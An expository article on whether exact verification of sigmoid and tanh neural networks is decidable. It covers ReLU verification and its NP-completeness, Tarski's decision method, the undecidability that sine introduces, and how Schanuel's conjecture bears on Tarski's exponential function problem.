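# Verifying sigmoid and tanh neural networks: whether the problem is decidable, and how it is done in practice

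## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and what does the activation function change?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of many simple parts whose parameters come from training on examples. Verifying a network means proving that no allowed input leads to a forbidden output. Testing cannot prove this, because it checks only finitely many inputs, and even one input number that ranges over an interval can take infinitely many values.

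Much of the interest in such proofs comes from safety-critical uses. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and outputs advice, such as a turn or "clear of conflict". They proved, for example, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close enough and on a collision course.

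Whether an algorithm can always settle a verification question depends on the network's activation function. An algorithm exists for the simplest common activation function, though it can be very slow. Nobody knows whether one exists for the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh.

### Networks, specifications and queries

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a feed-forward network as a sequence of layers. A layer with weight matrix A, bias vector b and activation function f maps an input vector x to f(Ax + b). Each row of A belongs to one neuron, which computes a weighted sum z = b + a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ of its inputs and applies f to z. The output of one layer is the input of the next, and the last layer often outputs its sums without applying an activation function. Weights and biases are rational numbers, so that a network has a finite description that an algorithm can take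 as input, but the network's inputs may be any real numbers.

Without the activation function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can, since a chain of linear steps is itself a linear step. The most common activation in the verification literature is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and leaves positive z unchanged. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(-z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (exp(z) - exp(-z))/(exp(z) + exp(-z)), has a similar shape but rises from -1 to 1.

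A specification defines which inputs are allowed and what the outputs must then satisfy. Nobody can write down a formula for the set of all pictures of dogs, so we can't formally specify the obvious requirement that an image classifier label them all "dog". Bollig remarks that anyone who could write such a formula would probably not need the network. Other desirable properties do have formulas, for example that a loan decision should stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes, or that a small network meant to replace a large one should give the same classifications.

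Robustness is a common example of a property to verify. A classifier has one output per class and assigns the class with the largest output. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, calls a network robust at an input x̄, with tolerance ε and class j, if output j is the largest for every x within distance ε of x̄. If distance is measured as the largest change in any single coordinate, the allowed inputs form a box around x̄. For a grey-scale image with ε = 0.01, the box contains every image in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.01.

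A verification query is the question of whether some allowed input makes the output violate the specification. A "yes" comes with a counterexample, while a "no" is a proof that the property holds. Robustness requires one query for each rival class k, which is whether the box contains an x at which output k is at least as large as output j (or strictly larger, if ties count in favour of j). Katz and colleagues ran queries of this type on one of the aircraft networks, at five input points with five tolerances each. At one of the points they proved robustness for a tolerance of 0.025 and found a counterexample within 0.05, so the largest tolerance for which the network is robust there lies between those values.

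### Sound, complete, decidable

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, call a verifier sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it always stops with an answer, whatever the query. Neither property is enough on its own. A program that runs forever on every query is sound, since it never gives a wrong answer, and a program that immediately prints "no violation" for every query is complete. Many practical tools may stop with "unknown", which keeps them sound but makes them incomplete.

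A class of questions, such as all verification queries about ReLU networks, is decidable if one algorithm stops with the correct yes or no answer on every question in the class. For verification, this means that a sound and complete verifier for the class can exist. A single query about one network and one specification is trivially decidable, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody can tell which.

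A class is undecidable if there is a proof that no such algorithm exists. For example, suppose a ReLU network with four neurons per layer repeatedly takes its own output as its next input. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that it is undecidable whether some starting point in a given box ever reaches another given box, with no limit on the number of rounds. Such networks can simulate any computer program step by step, so an algorithm for this problem could also be used to determine which programs eventually halt, and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

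The same question becomes decidable if the number of rounds is limited, because T rounds of one network are equivalent to a single network T times as deep. Answering it may still take far too long. A faster computer or a better method can reduce the running time, but neither can make an undecidable class of questions decidable.

Nobody knows whether exact verification of sigmoid and tanh networks is decidable. Nobody has found an algorithm that is guaranteed to end with a correct answer on such networks, or proved that there is none. Isac and colleagues knew of no such algorithm in 2023, and in November 2026 Bournez and colleagues still wrote that the decidability of the constraints involved "rests on contested hypotheses".

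### Why ReLU networks are decidable

A ReLU neuron has only two ways to behave. If its weighted sum is negative or zero it is off, and its output is 0. Otherwise it is on and passes the sum along. Bollig writes this as a formula about the neuron's inputs x₁, …, xₘ, its sum z and its output y:

z = b + a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ, and either (z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

Variables here are only added together or multiplied by fixed numbers, so the formula is one of linear arithmetic. Joining the formulas of all neurons, the limits on the inputs and the violation of the specification with "and" gives a formula that some choice of real numbers satisfies exactly when a counterexample exists. As Wurm (2026) points out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, the length of this formula grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

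Fixing each neuron as either on or off removes the "or" and leaves a list of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming, a standard technique with fast algorithms, determines whether such a list has a solution. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so there are at most 2ⁿ linear programs to solve. If any of them has a solution, its x is a counterexample, and if none does, the property holds for every allowed input. This procedure always finishes with the correct answer, so verification of ReLU networks is decidable.

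A network from Bollig's notes with three hidden neurons shows the method at work:

y = ReLU(x₁ - x₂) + ReLU(x₂) - ReLU(-x₂).

Let the specification be that y is never smaller than x₁, for any real x₁ and x₂. There are eight patterns. Two of them have the second and third neurons both on, which would need x₂ to be positive and negative at once, so those programs have no solution. In the other six, the last two terms add up to x₂. If the first neuron is on, y = x₁ - x₂ + x₂ = x₁. If it is off, then x₁ ≤ x₂ and y = x₂, which is again at least x₁. No pattern leaves room for y < x₁, and eight finite checks have settled the matter for the whole plane. (The network in fact computes the larger of its two inputs.)

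Checking all 2ⁿ patterns one by one is impractical when n is large. Each of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLU neurons, which makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Katz and colleagues' algorithm tries to avoid this by letting neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairing them one at a time, and splitting into cases only when repair keeps failing. In their experiments, many neurons never needed a split, but this is not guaranteed for other networks.

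### How hard the ReLU problem is

Katz and colleagues also stated that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a polynomial in the length of the question. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. No one knows whether such algorithms exist, and this open question is known as P versus NP.

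The statement was correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) found a gap in each half of its proof and fixed both in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*.

The 2017 proof of membership in NP used the violating input itself as the certificate. That input is a list of real numbers, and the proof did not limit how many digits they might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on-off pattern, which takes one bit per neuron and can be checked by solving a single linear program. This also gives the missing limit, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution also has one that can be written with a modest number of digits.

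The other half has to show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, and here the idea is to hide a logic puzzle inside a network. The puzzle is 3SAT. It gives a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all clauses together. Bollig's worked example has three clauses:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃), (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃), (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

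1 stands for true and 0 for false. Negation is 1 - x, which is linear. A clause with entries r₁, r₂, r₃ becomes 1 - ReLU(1 - r₁ - r₂ - r₃), which equals 0 if all three entries are 0 and equals 1 otherwise. The last layer adds up the clauses. The sum is 3 when X₂ and X₃ are true and the rest are false, but it is 2 when only X₂ is true, because the third clause fails. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones gives an output of 3, and checking whether such an input exists is a verification query.

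One thing is still missing. The inputs of a network are real numbers, and no system of linear inequalities can confine an input to the two values 0 and 1 while excluding everything between. Katz and colleagues added neurons that were meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange noticed that these neurons let every value between 0 and 1 through: an input of 0.5 passes as easily as an input of 0. Their replacement is

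ReLU(1/2 - x) + ReLU(x - 1/2) - 1/2,

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else. Requiring it to be zero for every input completes the reduction.

Limiting the network's depth or width alone does little to make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange showed that it stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output, and Bournez and colleagues showed that it stays NP-complete with only four neurons per layer. But if the total number of ReLU neurons is bounded by a constant, so is the number of activation patterns, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

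The 2ⁿ cases are the number that one simple method checks, and NP-completeness does not prove that every method must check that many. Anthropic and OpenAI proved in October 2026 that even 3SAT can be solved in less than exponential time. According to Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT, and P = NP remains open. For ReLU networks, the open question is how fast an exact verifier can be.

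### What a sigmoid or tanh neuron changes

Replace ReLU by the sigmoid and most of the encoding survives. The weighted sum z is still linear in the inputs. The link between z and the output y becomes, in Bollig's form,

y · (1 + exp(z)) = exp(z),

and for tanh it becomes

y · (exp(2z) + 1) = exp(2z) - 1.

Sigmoid constraints cannot be written exactly in linear arithmetic. A ReLU constraint can be split into two linear cases because its graph consists of two straight pieces, but the sigmoid's graph has no straight piece, so any finite set of line segments only approximates it. Practical verifiers therefore enclose the curve between straight lines, a step called linear relaxation, which loses exactness.

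Polynomials cannot describe the sigmoid curve either. Solving the sigmoid equation for the exponential gives exp(z) = y/(1 - y), so a description of the sigmoid by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities would also give one for the exponential function. No such description exists, because the exponential eventually outgrows every function that polynomial conditions can define. If the activation were z², the constraint y = z · z would at least be polynomial, and algorithms exist for polynomial constraints.

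Even checking a proposed counterexample is harder for a sigmoid network than for a ReLU network. A ReLU network gives a rational output for a rational input, so the output can be compared with the specification using exact arithmetic on fractions. The output of a sigmoid network is in general not rational, and, as Wurm notes, it need not even be the root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. It might therefore be impossible to determine exactly which of two outputs is larger, because computing more digits eventually separates two numbers that differ, but no finite number of digits can show that they are equal.

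The exponential in a network's last layer can sometimes be left out before verification. A classifier with two classes often ends in a single sigmoid and picks the first class if the output exceeds 1/2. This happens exactly when the sigmoid's input z is positive, so the verifier can check the sign of z instead. Softmax turns a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ into positive shares exp(xᵢ)/(exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)) that add up to 1. The largest number receives the largest share, so a specification about which class the network picks can refer to the numbers before softmax.

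That trick fails inside a network, where language models use these functions. Their attention layers compute averages weighted by softmax shares, and later layers depend on the actual values of those shares. Polynomial arithmetic also cannot express two activations common in language models. SiLU, also known as Swish, is z times the sigmoid of z. GELU is z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most z. Φ is an integral of an exponential and cannot be written as a finite formula of polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms. A method that handled exp perfectly would cover SiLU and softmax directly, but GELU would need further work.

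### A network with two tanh neurons

The difficulty already appears in a network small enough to evaluate with a pocket calculator. It has one input x between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons with weights 2 and 1, no bias and tanh as the activation. The output layer subtracts the second neuron from the first:

y = tanh(2x) - tanh(x).

The specification is that y is at most 0.5. Written out, the verification query is whether there are real numbers x, h₁, h₂ and y with

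- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1,
- h₁ · (exp(4x) + 1) = exp(4x) - 1,
- h₂ · (exp(2x) + 1) = exp(2x) - 1,
- y = h₁ - h₂ and y > 0.5.

Only the second and third lines are nonlinear. At x = 0 both neurons give 0, so y = 0. At x = 0.5 the output is tanh(1) - tanh(0.5), or about 0.299. At x = 1 it is tanh(2) - tanh(1), or about 0.202. All three values are within the limit, but the output is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so checking only the two ends of the interval would not be enough.

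## Which statements about real numbers can an algorithm decide once exponentials or sines are allowed?

The query about the two tanh neurons is whether real numbers with certain properties exist, and exp is the only part of it that goes beyond ordinary algebra. An algorithm can always answer such a question if the conditions use only addition, multiplication and comparison. Once sine is also allowed, no algorithm can answer every such question. If exp is allowed instead of sine, nobody knows whether an algorithm exists, but a widely believed conjecture in number theory implies that one does.

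### Tarski's theorem

The statements in question are first-order statements, which combine equations and inequalities between real numbers using "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers "for every real number x" and "there is a real number x". An example is "every positive number has a square root". Verification queries are particularly simple because they use only the quantifier "there is". The theory of the reals with given operations is the set of all true first-order statements that use those operations.

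For addition, multiplication and order, Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that separates the true statements from the false ones, and published it in *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*, a book of 1951 that Springer reprinted in 1998. The algorithm works by quantifier elimination: it replaces a formula that contains a quantifier by an equivalent formula without it. School algebra has an example. The formula "there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when

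b² - 4c ≥ 0,

and x has disappeared from the condition.

Quantifier elimination removes nested quantifiers one at a time, starting with the innermost. For example, in the statement "for every b there is an x with x² + bx + 1 = 0", the inner part is equivalent to b² - 4 ≥ 0, which leaves "for every b, b² - 4 ≥ 0". A quadratic b² + pb + q is nonnegative for every b exactly when p² - 4q ≤ 0. Here p = 0 and q = -4, so the whole statement is equivalent to 16 ≤ 0, which is false. Any statement without free variables reduces in this way to a comparison between particular numbers.

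The same principle applies to polynomials of higher degree, but the quadratic formula is no longer enough. In 1829 Charles Sturm showed how to count the real roots of any polynomial by dividing it by its derivative, continuing to divide with remainder, and looking at the signs of the results. For x² + bx + c, the derivative is 2x + b and the remainder is c - b²/4, which is the discriminant b² - 4c divided by -4. Tarski extended the count to systems of polynomial equations and inequalities.

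Tarski also proved that an explicit list of axioms for the theory is complete, meaning that for each statement of the theory, the axioms imply either the statement or its negation. According to *high school theorems* (2014), the axioms are the basic properties of addition and multiplication, together with the facts that every polynomial of odd degree has a root and every positive number has a square root. Completeness alone gives a crude algorithm for deciding a statement, which lists all possible proofs one after another until one ends in the statement or its negation.

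Deciding such statements can take an extremely long time. Programmers implemented Tarski's procedure in the 1950s, but according to WordDisk's *Decidability of first order theories of the real numbers*, it was too slow to reach any interesting result. Programs today often use cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which cuts space into cells on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign. Its worst-case running time is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for n variables, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6. James Davenport and Joos Heintz proved in 1988 that no method of eliminating quantifiers can avoid this growth, because for some formulas even the shortest equivalent without quantifiers is doubly exponentially long. Other methods can decide statements that use only "there is" in singly exponential time.

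### Why sine makes the theory undecidable

The corresponding theory of the integers is undecidable. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has an integer solution, which settled David Hilbert's tenth problem. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 shows the difference from the reals. The cube root of 42 and two zeros give a real solution, but nobody found an integer solution until 2019, and its numbers have 17 digits each.

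The undecidability of integer arithmetic does not carry over to Tarski's theory, even though the integers are real numbers, because no formula of that theory picks out the integers. After quantifier elimination, a formula about a single number x only compares finitely many polynomials in x with zero. Each polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so the formula changes between true and false only finitely many times as x increases, while a formula for "x is an integer" would have to change infinitely many times.

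Sine removes this protection. It is zero exactly at the multiples of π, and Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, use this to define the integers in one line:

for every w, if sin(w) = 0 then sin(x · w) = 0.

The formula is true exactly when x is an integer. If x is an integer and w = kπ, then x · w = (xk)π, which is again a multiple of π. If x is not an integer, w = π is a counterexample, since xπ is not a multiple of π.

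For any polynomial equation p(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 with integer coefficients, the statement "there are real numbers x₁, …, xₙ, each satisfying the formula above, with p(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0" is true exactly when the equation has an integer solution. An algorithm that decided every statement about the reals with sine would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem. Matiyasevich's theorem shows that no algorithm can do this, so the theory of the reals with addition, multiplication, order and sine is undecidable.

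This formula contains "for every w", which a verification query does not. But a small change gets rid of it. The only zero of sine between 3 and 4 is π, so x is an integer exactly when

there is a w with 3 < w < 4, sin(w) = 0 and sin(x · w) = 0.

Even the statements that use only "there is" are therefore undecidable once sine is available.

Daniel Richardson had proved a result of this kind in 1968, before Hilbert's tenth problem was solved. As Laczkovich recounts in *Elementary functions*, Richardson showed that no algorithm can tell whether a given elementary function has a real root. Elementary functions are those built from a few basic functions, such as exp and sine, by arithmetic and composition. One real variable is enough because functions like x · sin(x³) swing so fast and so widely that a single value of x can bring several of them close to any desired numbers at once. Later papers,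 including Wang's *The undecidability of the existence of zeros of real elementary functions* (1974), proved the same for smaller classes of functions. The smallest class that Laczkovich knew of consists of the functions built from 1, x, sin(xⁿ) and sin(x · sin(xⁿ)), for n = 1, 2, and so on, by addition, subtraction and multiplication.

The proof also depends on multiplication to form the product x · w inside the sine. Karimov and colleagues report that the theory of the reals with addition, order and sine, but without multiplication, is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The answer for exp depends on the same conjecture.

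### Sine on a bounded interval

The proof of undecidability does not work if statements may use sine only on a bounded interval. Between 0 and 100, for example, sine has only 32 zeros, from 0 to 31π, and dividing them by π gives the integers from 0 to 31. A longer interval gives more integers, but still finitely many. The proof requires all the integers because it relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, where nobody can say in advance how large the solution of an equation might be.

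Although that proof fails, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in a different way that the theory of the reals with exp everywhere, and with sine and cosine on a bounded interval, is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Their result is unpublished, but Karimov and colleagues describe it. Assuming the same conjecture, Laczkovich showed that an algorithm can tell whether a function built from 1, x, sin(xⁿ) and cos(xⁿ) by addition, subtraction and multiplication has a root in a given interval.

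### Tarski's question about exp

Tarski asked, in the same work that contains his theorem, whether the theory remains decidable when statements may also use exp (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026, *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field*). This question is called Tarski's exponential function problem.

No algorithm can decide every statement about the complex numbers once the exponential is allowed, because such statements can define the integers. The complex exponential includes sine, since exp(ix) = cos(x) + i · sin(x), and exp(w) = 1 holds exactly when w is an integer multiple of 2πi. A complex number x is therefore an integer exactly when exp(x · w) = 1 for every w with exp(w) = 1. *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, also by Laczkovich, proves that even the statements that use only "there is" are undecidable for the complex exponential.

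On the real numbers exp never repeats a value. It rises steadily and takes each positive value exactly once, so it has no row of zeros to serve as a copy of the integers. Could some more complicated formula with exp still define them? Tarski's own method can't rule this out, because quantifier elimination fails for exp. Consider the formula

there is a u with y = x · u and z = x · exp(u).

For x ≠ 0, the formula means z = x · exp(y/x). The points (x, y, z) that satisfy it form a surface, and no nontrivial equation built only from x, y, z, addition, multiplication and exp holds on the whole surface. The quantifier therefore cannot be eliminated. This counterexample is due to William Osgood (1916).

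Wilkie proved the next best thing in 1996. Every formula with exp is equivalent to one whose only quantifiers are "there is", all of them at the front. Logicians call this property model completeness. In geometric terms, every set that a formula defines is the shadow of the solution set of a single equation

p(x₁, …, xₙ, exp(x₁), …, exp(xₙ)) = 0,

where p is a polynomial, and "shadow" means that some of the coordinates have been dropped.

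Askold Khovanskii had already shown in 1980 that such a solution set has only finitely many connected pieces. With one variable, the reason is simple. Between any two zeros of a smooth function, its derivative has a zero, so a function can have at most one more zero than its derivative. The third derivative of exp(x) - 100x² is exp(x), which has no zeros, so exp(x) - 100x² has at most three zeros, and it does have three. This argument does not work for sine, because its derivatives are again sines and cosines, which have infinitely many zeros.

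A projection of a set with finitely many connected pieces also has finitely many connected pieces, and a connected piece of the real line is a point or an interval. So every set of real numbers that a formula with exp defines is a finite union of points and intervals. Structures with this property are called o-minimal. The set of integers is not a finite union of points and intervals, so no formula with exp defines it among the reals, and the undecidability proof for sine cannot work for exp.

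### Why this does not yet give an algorithm

Wilkie's theorem limits the shape of the sets that formulas can define, but it doesn't show how to decide which statements are true. As an artificial example, let c be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth decimal digit is 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts, and 0 if it runs forever. If we add c as a constant to the operations in Tarski's theorem, formulas still define only finite unions of points and intervals, because c is one more coefficient in a polynomial. But an algorithm that could decide statements such as c > 0.1011 could compute every digit of c and so determine which programs halt. No algorithm can do that, so this theory is undecidable even though its definable sets are as simple as Tarski's.

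Unlike c, the values of the exponential function can be computed to any number of digits. But no number of digits can prove that two values are exactly equal, a difficulty that also arises with the outputs of sigmoid networks. For example, the function exp(x) - 1 - x is zero at x = 0 and positive everywhere else. Subtracting 10⁻⁵⁰ from it gives a function with two zeros, while adding 10⁻⁵⁰ gives one with none. Algebra shows that the minimum of the original function is exactly zero. For other expressions, settling such questions requires knowing which exact equalities between exponentials can occur, which is a question of number theory.

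### Schanuel's conjecture

Numbers β₁, …, βₖ are linearly independent over the rationals if a₁β₁ + … + aₖβₖ = 0, with rational coefficients, only when all the coefficients are zero. They are algebraically independent if no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients equals zero when evaluated at them. Algebraic independence is the stricter condition. For example, 1 and √2 are linearly independent, but they are not algebraically independent because √2 satisfies x² - 2 = 0. A single number that is algebraically independent is called transcendental.

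Stephen Schanuel's conjecture dates from the 1960s. In the form that Karimov and colleagues give, it is the following statement: if the complex numbers β₁, …, βₖ are linearly independent over the rationals, then the 2k numbers

β₁, …, βₖ, exp(β₁), …, exp(βₖ)

include k that are algebraically independent. Roughly, exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations by accident, only those that follow from rules such as exp(x + y) = exp(x) · exp(y).

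The conjecture implies that e and π are algebraically independent. The numbers β₁ = 1 and β₂ = iπ are linearly independent over the rationals because one is real and the other imaginary. Their exponentials are e and -1, so by the conjecture two of the four numbers 1, iπ, e and -1 are algebraically independent. Those two must be iπ and e, since 1 and -1 are rational. Because i is algebraic, π and e are then algebraically independent as well.

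It remains to replace iπ by π. Suppose some nonzero polynomial P with rational coefficients satisfied P(π, e) = 0. The product P(-iX, Y) · P(iX, Y) is also a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients, and it is zero at X = iπ and Y = e because its first factor there is P(π, e). That contradicts the independence of iπ and e, so π and e are algebraically independent, and e + π and e · π would both be transcendental. Karimov and colleagues say the independence of e and π is widely expected but not yet proved.

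Mathematicians have proved the conjecture in some special cases. The case k = 1 is the Hermite–Lindemann theorem: if α is not zero, at least one of α and exp(α) is transcendental. If all the βs are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients, the conjecture becomes the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, as Kojelis and Lutz (2026) explain in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and Their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*. Alan Baker's 1966 theorem on linear relations between logarithms implies, for example, that log 2, log 3 and log 5 satisfy no nontrivial linear equation with rational coefficients, even one with a constant term. Schanuel's conjecture would also exclude polynomial equations of every higher degree.

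*An introduction to the strategy of transcendence proofs* (Waldschmidt, 2026) explains the method behind most of these theorems. To prove the Hermite–Lindemann theorem, one assumes that α and exp(α) are both algebraic, meaning roots of nonzero polynomials with rational coefficients. One then chooses a nonzero polynomial P with integer coefficients so that the function P(z, exp(z)) has many zeros, counted with multiplicity, at multiples of α. A function with many zeros in a disc is very small there, and so are its derivatives. At the chosen points these values are algebraic, and a nonzero algebraic number of limited complexity cannot be that small. The function therefore has further zeros, and repeating the argument shows that it must be zero everywhere, which is impossible because no such polynomial relation holds between z and exp(z).

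The method falls well short of proving Schanuel's conjecture. It shows that if x₁ and x₂ are linearly independent, and y₁, y₂ and y₃ are linearly independent, then at least one of the six numbers exp(xᵢ · yⱼ) is transcendental. The corresponding statement with only two y's, and so four exponentials, is still a conjecture. The proof requires the number of x's times the number of y's to be larger than their sum. Waldschmidt notes that the argument "just misses" the case of two x's and two y's, where the product and the sum are both four.

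### From the conjecture to an algorithm

Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that Schanuel's conjecture for real numbers implies a positive answer to Tarski's question. Karimov and colleagues explain how the algorithm works. All true statements about the reals with exp follow from a set of axioms that a computer can list, together with the true statements of the form "there are x₁, …, xₙ such that …". To decide a statement, the algorithm lists the axioms, looks for true statements of that form, and draws conclusions from everything it has found so far until it derives either the statement or its negation. One of the two is true, so the algorithm will eventually derive it, as long as it can confirm every true "there are" statement after finitely many steps.

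To confirm one, the program first turns it into a single equation. An inequality F < 0 becomes F + exp(t) = 0 with a new variable t, because exp(t) takes every positive value and no others. In the tanh query, for instance, y > 0.5 becomes 0.5 - y + exp(t) = 0. Several equations become one by adding their squares, since a sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero. The remaining question is whether

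p(x₁, …, xₙ, exp(x₁), …, exp(xₙ)) = 0

has a real solution.

The solutions may form a curve or a surface, with no isolated points. Wilkie proved that if any solution exists, then at least one solution, γ, is also an isolated solution of an additional system of n such equations in n unknowns. The solution sets of these n equations cross cleanly at γ instead of merely touching. The program can therefore use Newton's method, which improves an approximate solution step by step, together with a standard test that, when passed, guarantees exactly one solution of the system within a given distance of a given rational point. The program tries every combination of system, rational point and distance in turn, so it eventually reaches a suitable one if one exists.

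The last step is to check that γ, which solves the additional system, also solves the original equation exactly. Suppose the additional system is the single equation exp(x) = 163, so that γ = log 163, and the original equation is 32x - 163 = 0. At γ the left-hand side is about 0.0000064. A calculation to four decimal places gives zero, but a few more digits show that log 163 is not a solution. If the value had been exactly zero, the program would have needed a proof, because no number of digits could establish that.

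If the conjecture is true, every exact equality has an algebraic reason that the program can find. For example, x = log 2 and y = log 8 satisfy y - 3x = 0 because 8 = 2³. So whenever γ is a solution, a search through the possible reasons ends with a proof.

Schanuel's conjecture guarantees only that the algorithm stops. If the conjecture is false, the algorithm might run forever on some statements, but any answer it gives is still correct, because it confirms a solution only when it has a proof. In the terms used for verifiers, it is sound without any assumption, and complete if the conjecture holds.

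Macintyre and Wilkie also identified exactly the number theory needed to solve the problem, which they call the weak Schanuel's conjecture. It asserts that an algorithm can take the equation and the additional system and compute a whole number η such that, if the left-hand side of the equation is at most 1/η in size at an isolated solution γ of the system, it is exactly zero there. The program then only has to calculate the left-hand side precisely enough to tell whether its size exceeds 1/η. In the example with log 163, any η above 156,000 works.

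Such an η always exists. By Khovanskii's theorem the system has only finitely many isolated solutions, so the left-hand side takes only finitely many values at them, and we can choose 1/η smaller than the smallest nonzero value. It is not known whether an algorithm can find η. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the theory of the reals with exp is decidable if and only if such an algorithm exists. A counterexample to Schanuel's original conjecture would therefore not show that the theory is undecidable, because the weak version might still be true.

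### An explicit list of axioms

Berarducci and Gallinaro gave a new proof of the Macintyre–Wilkie result in June 2026. It follows the pattern of Tarski's complete axioms. Their axioms for the reals with exp are

- the usual rules for addition, multiplication and order,
- exp(0) = 1, and exp is its own derivative,
- every nonempty set that a formula defines, and that has an upper bound, has a least upper bound.

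The last line stands for infinitely many axioms, one for each formula, but a computer can list them all. Berarducci and Gallinaro prove that if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers, these axioms imply every true statement about the reals with exp. The crude algorithm from Tarski's case then works here too. It lists proofs until one ends in the statement or its negation, and a separate search for solutions of equations is no longer necessary.

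They prove model completeness without any conjecture for the function that equals exp between -1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere, using a very similar list of axioms. They use Schanuel's conjecture only to get from model completeness to completeness.

Completeness is the hard part, as the example of sine shows. The reals with sine also satisfy the least-upper-bound axioms, since every nonempty bounded set of real numbers has a least upper bound. But their theory is undecidable, so no list of true axioms that a computer can produce is complete for the reals with sine. A complete list would give an algorithm for deciding the theory.

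Neither algorithm for exp is practical. Both search through all possible proofs, and nobody knows a useful upper bound on how long the search takes.

### The state of the problem in late 2026

AI systems settled many old mathematical problems in 2026, so a question that was open a year earlier may have an answer now. In early October, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one of the papers proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, settling a question about the distribution of primes that Andrew Granville and others had worked on for decades.

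Papers from the same month still treat Schanuel's conjecture as unproved. Kojelis and Lutz call it "a famous open problem" and prove their main theorem, about networks that process graphs, only by assuming it. They also mention that training and verifying sigmoid networks are both decidable if the conjecture is true. *Counting Bessel zeros and applications* (2026) also assumes the conjecture to prove that the zeros of certain functions from physics are algebraically independent.

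Tarski's question also remains open. Berarducci and Gallinaro's June proof of decidability depends on Schanuel's conjecture, and in September *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) described the decidability of the reals with exp as a conjecture. Most specialists expect a positive answer. Karimov and colleagues write that leading number theorists of the 1970s thought Schanuel's conjecture was very likely correct but extremely hard to prove, and that little has changed since.

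## Is verification of sigmoid and tanh networks undecidable?

Nobody has proved that verification of sigmoid and tanh networks is undecidable. For networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer activation called NLReLU, there is a proof that verification is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with the exponential function is decidable. Whether that theory is decidable is Tarski's exponential function problem. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, the theory is decidable, and so is verification of these networks.

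### Why people call it undecidable

Some papers on verification tools do use the word "undecidable". *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (2022) describes a solver, iSAT, that works with an "in general undecidable" theory of nonlinear constraints. In *Verisig* (2018), Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues write that verifying properties of the real numbers is "undecidable in general".

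Both remarks are about much larger classes of questions than the verification of sigmoid and tanh networks. The solver accepts transcendental functions in general, and any language that combines ordinary arithmetic with an unrestricted sine is undecidable. But part of an undecidable class can be decidable, as with polynomial constraints, which belong to the same language and can all be decided by Tarski's algorithm. Sigmoid networks need exp but not sine, and Ivanov and colleagues also say that decidability with exp is an open question.

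Claims in surveys tend to be more cautious. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) says only that the problems of training networks with activations such as the sigmoid "might not be even decidable".

Another likely source of confusion is that verification is undecidable for recurrent networks, though for a reason unrelated to exp (see the end of this section).

### From networks to formulas with exp

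Ivanov and colleagues proved one direction of the equivalence in 2018, while building a tool for networks that control physical systems. They replaced each sigmoid neuron with its equation, y · (1 + exp(z)) = exp(z), which turns the query into a statement about real numbers that uses only arithmetic, order and exp. An algorithm that decides the theory of the reals with exp would then answer the query. The result covers networks with any number of layers, and the conditions on their inputs and outputs can be any first-order statements with polynomials.

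The formal language has only the constants 0 and 1, so fractional weights must be encoded indirectly. For example, the term (3/7)x becomes a new variable v with the constraint 7v = 3x, where 7 and 3 are written as sums of ones.

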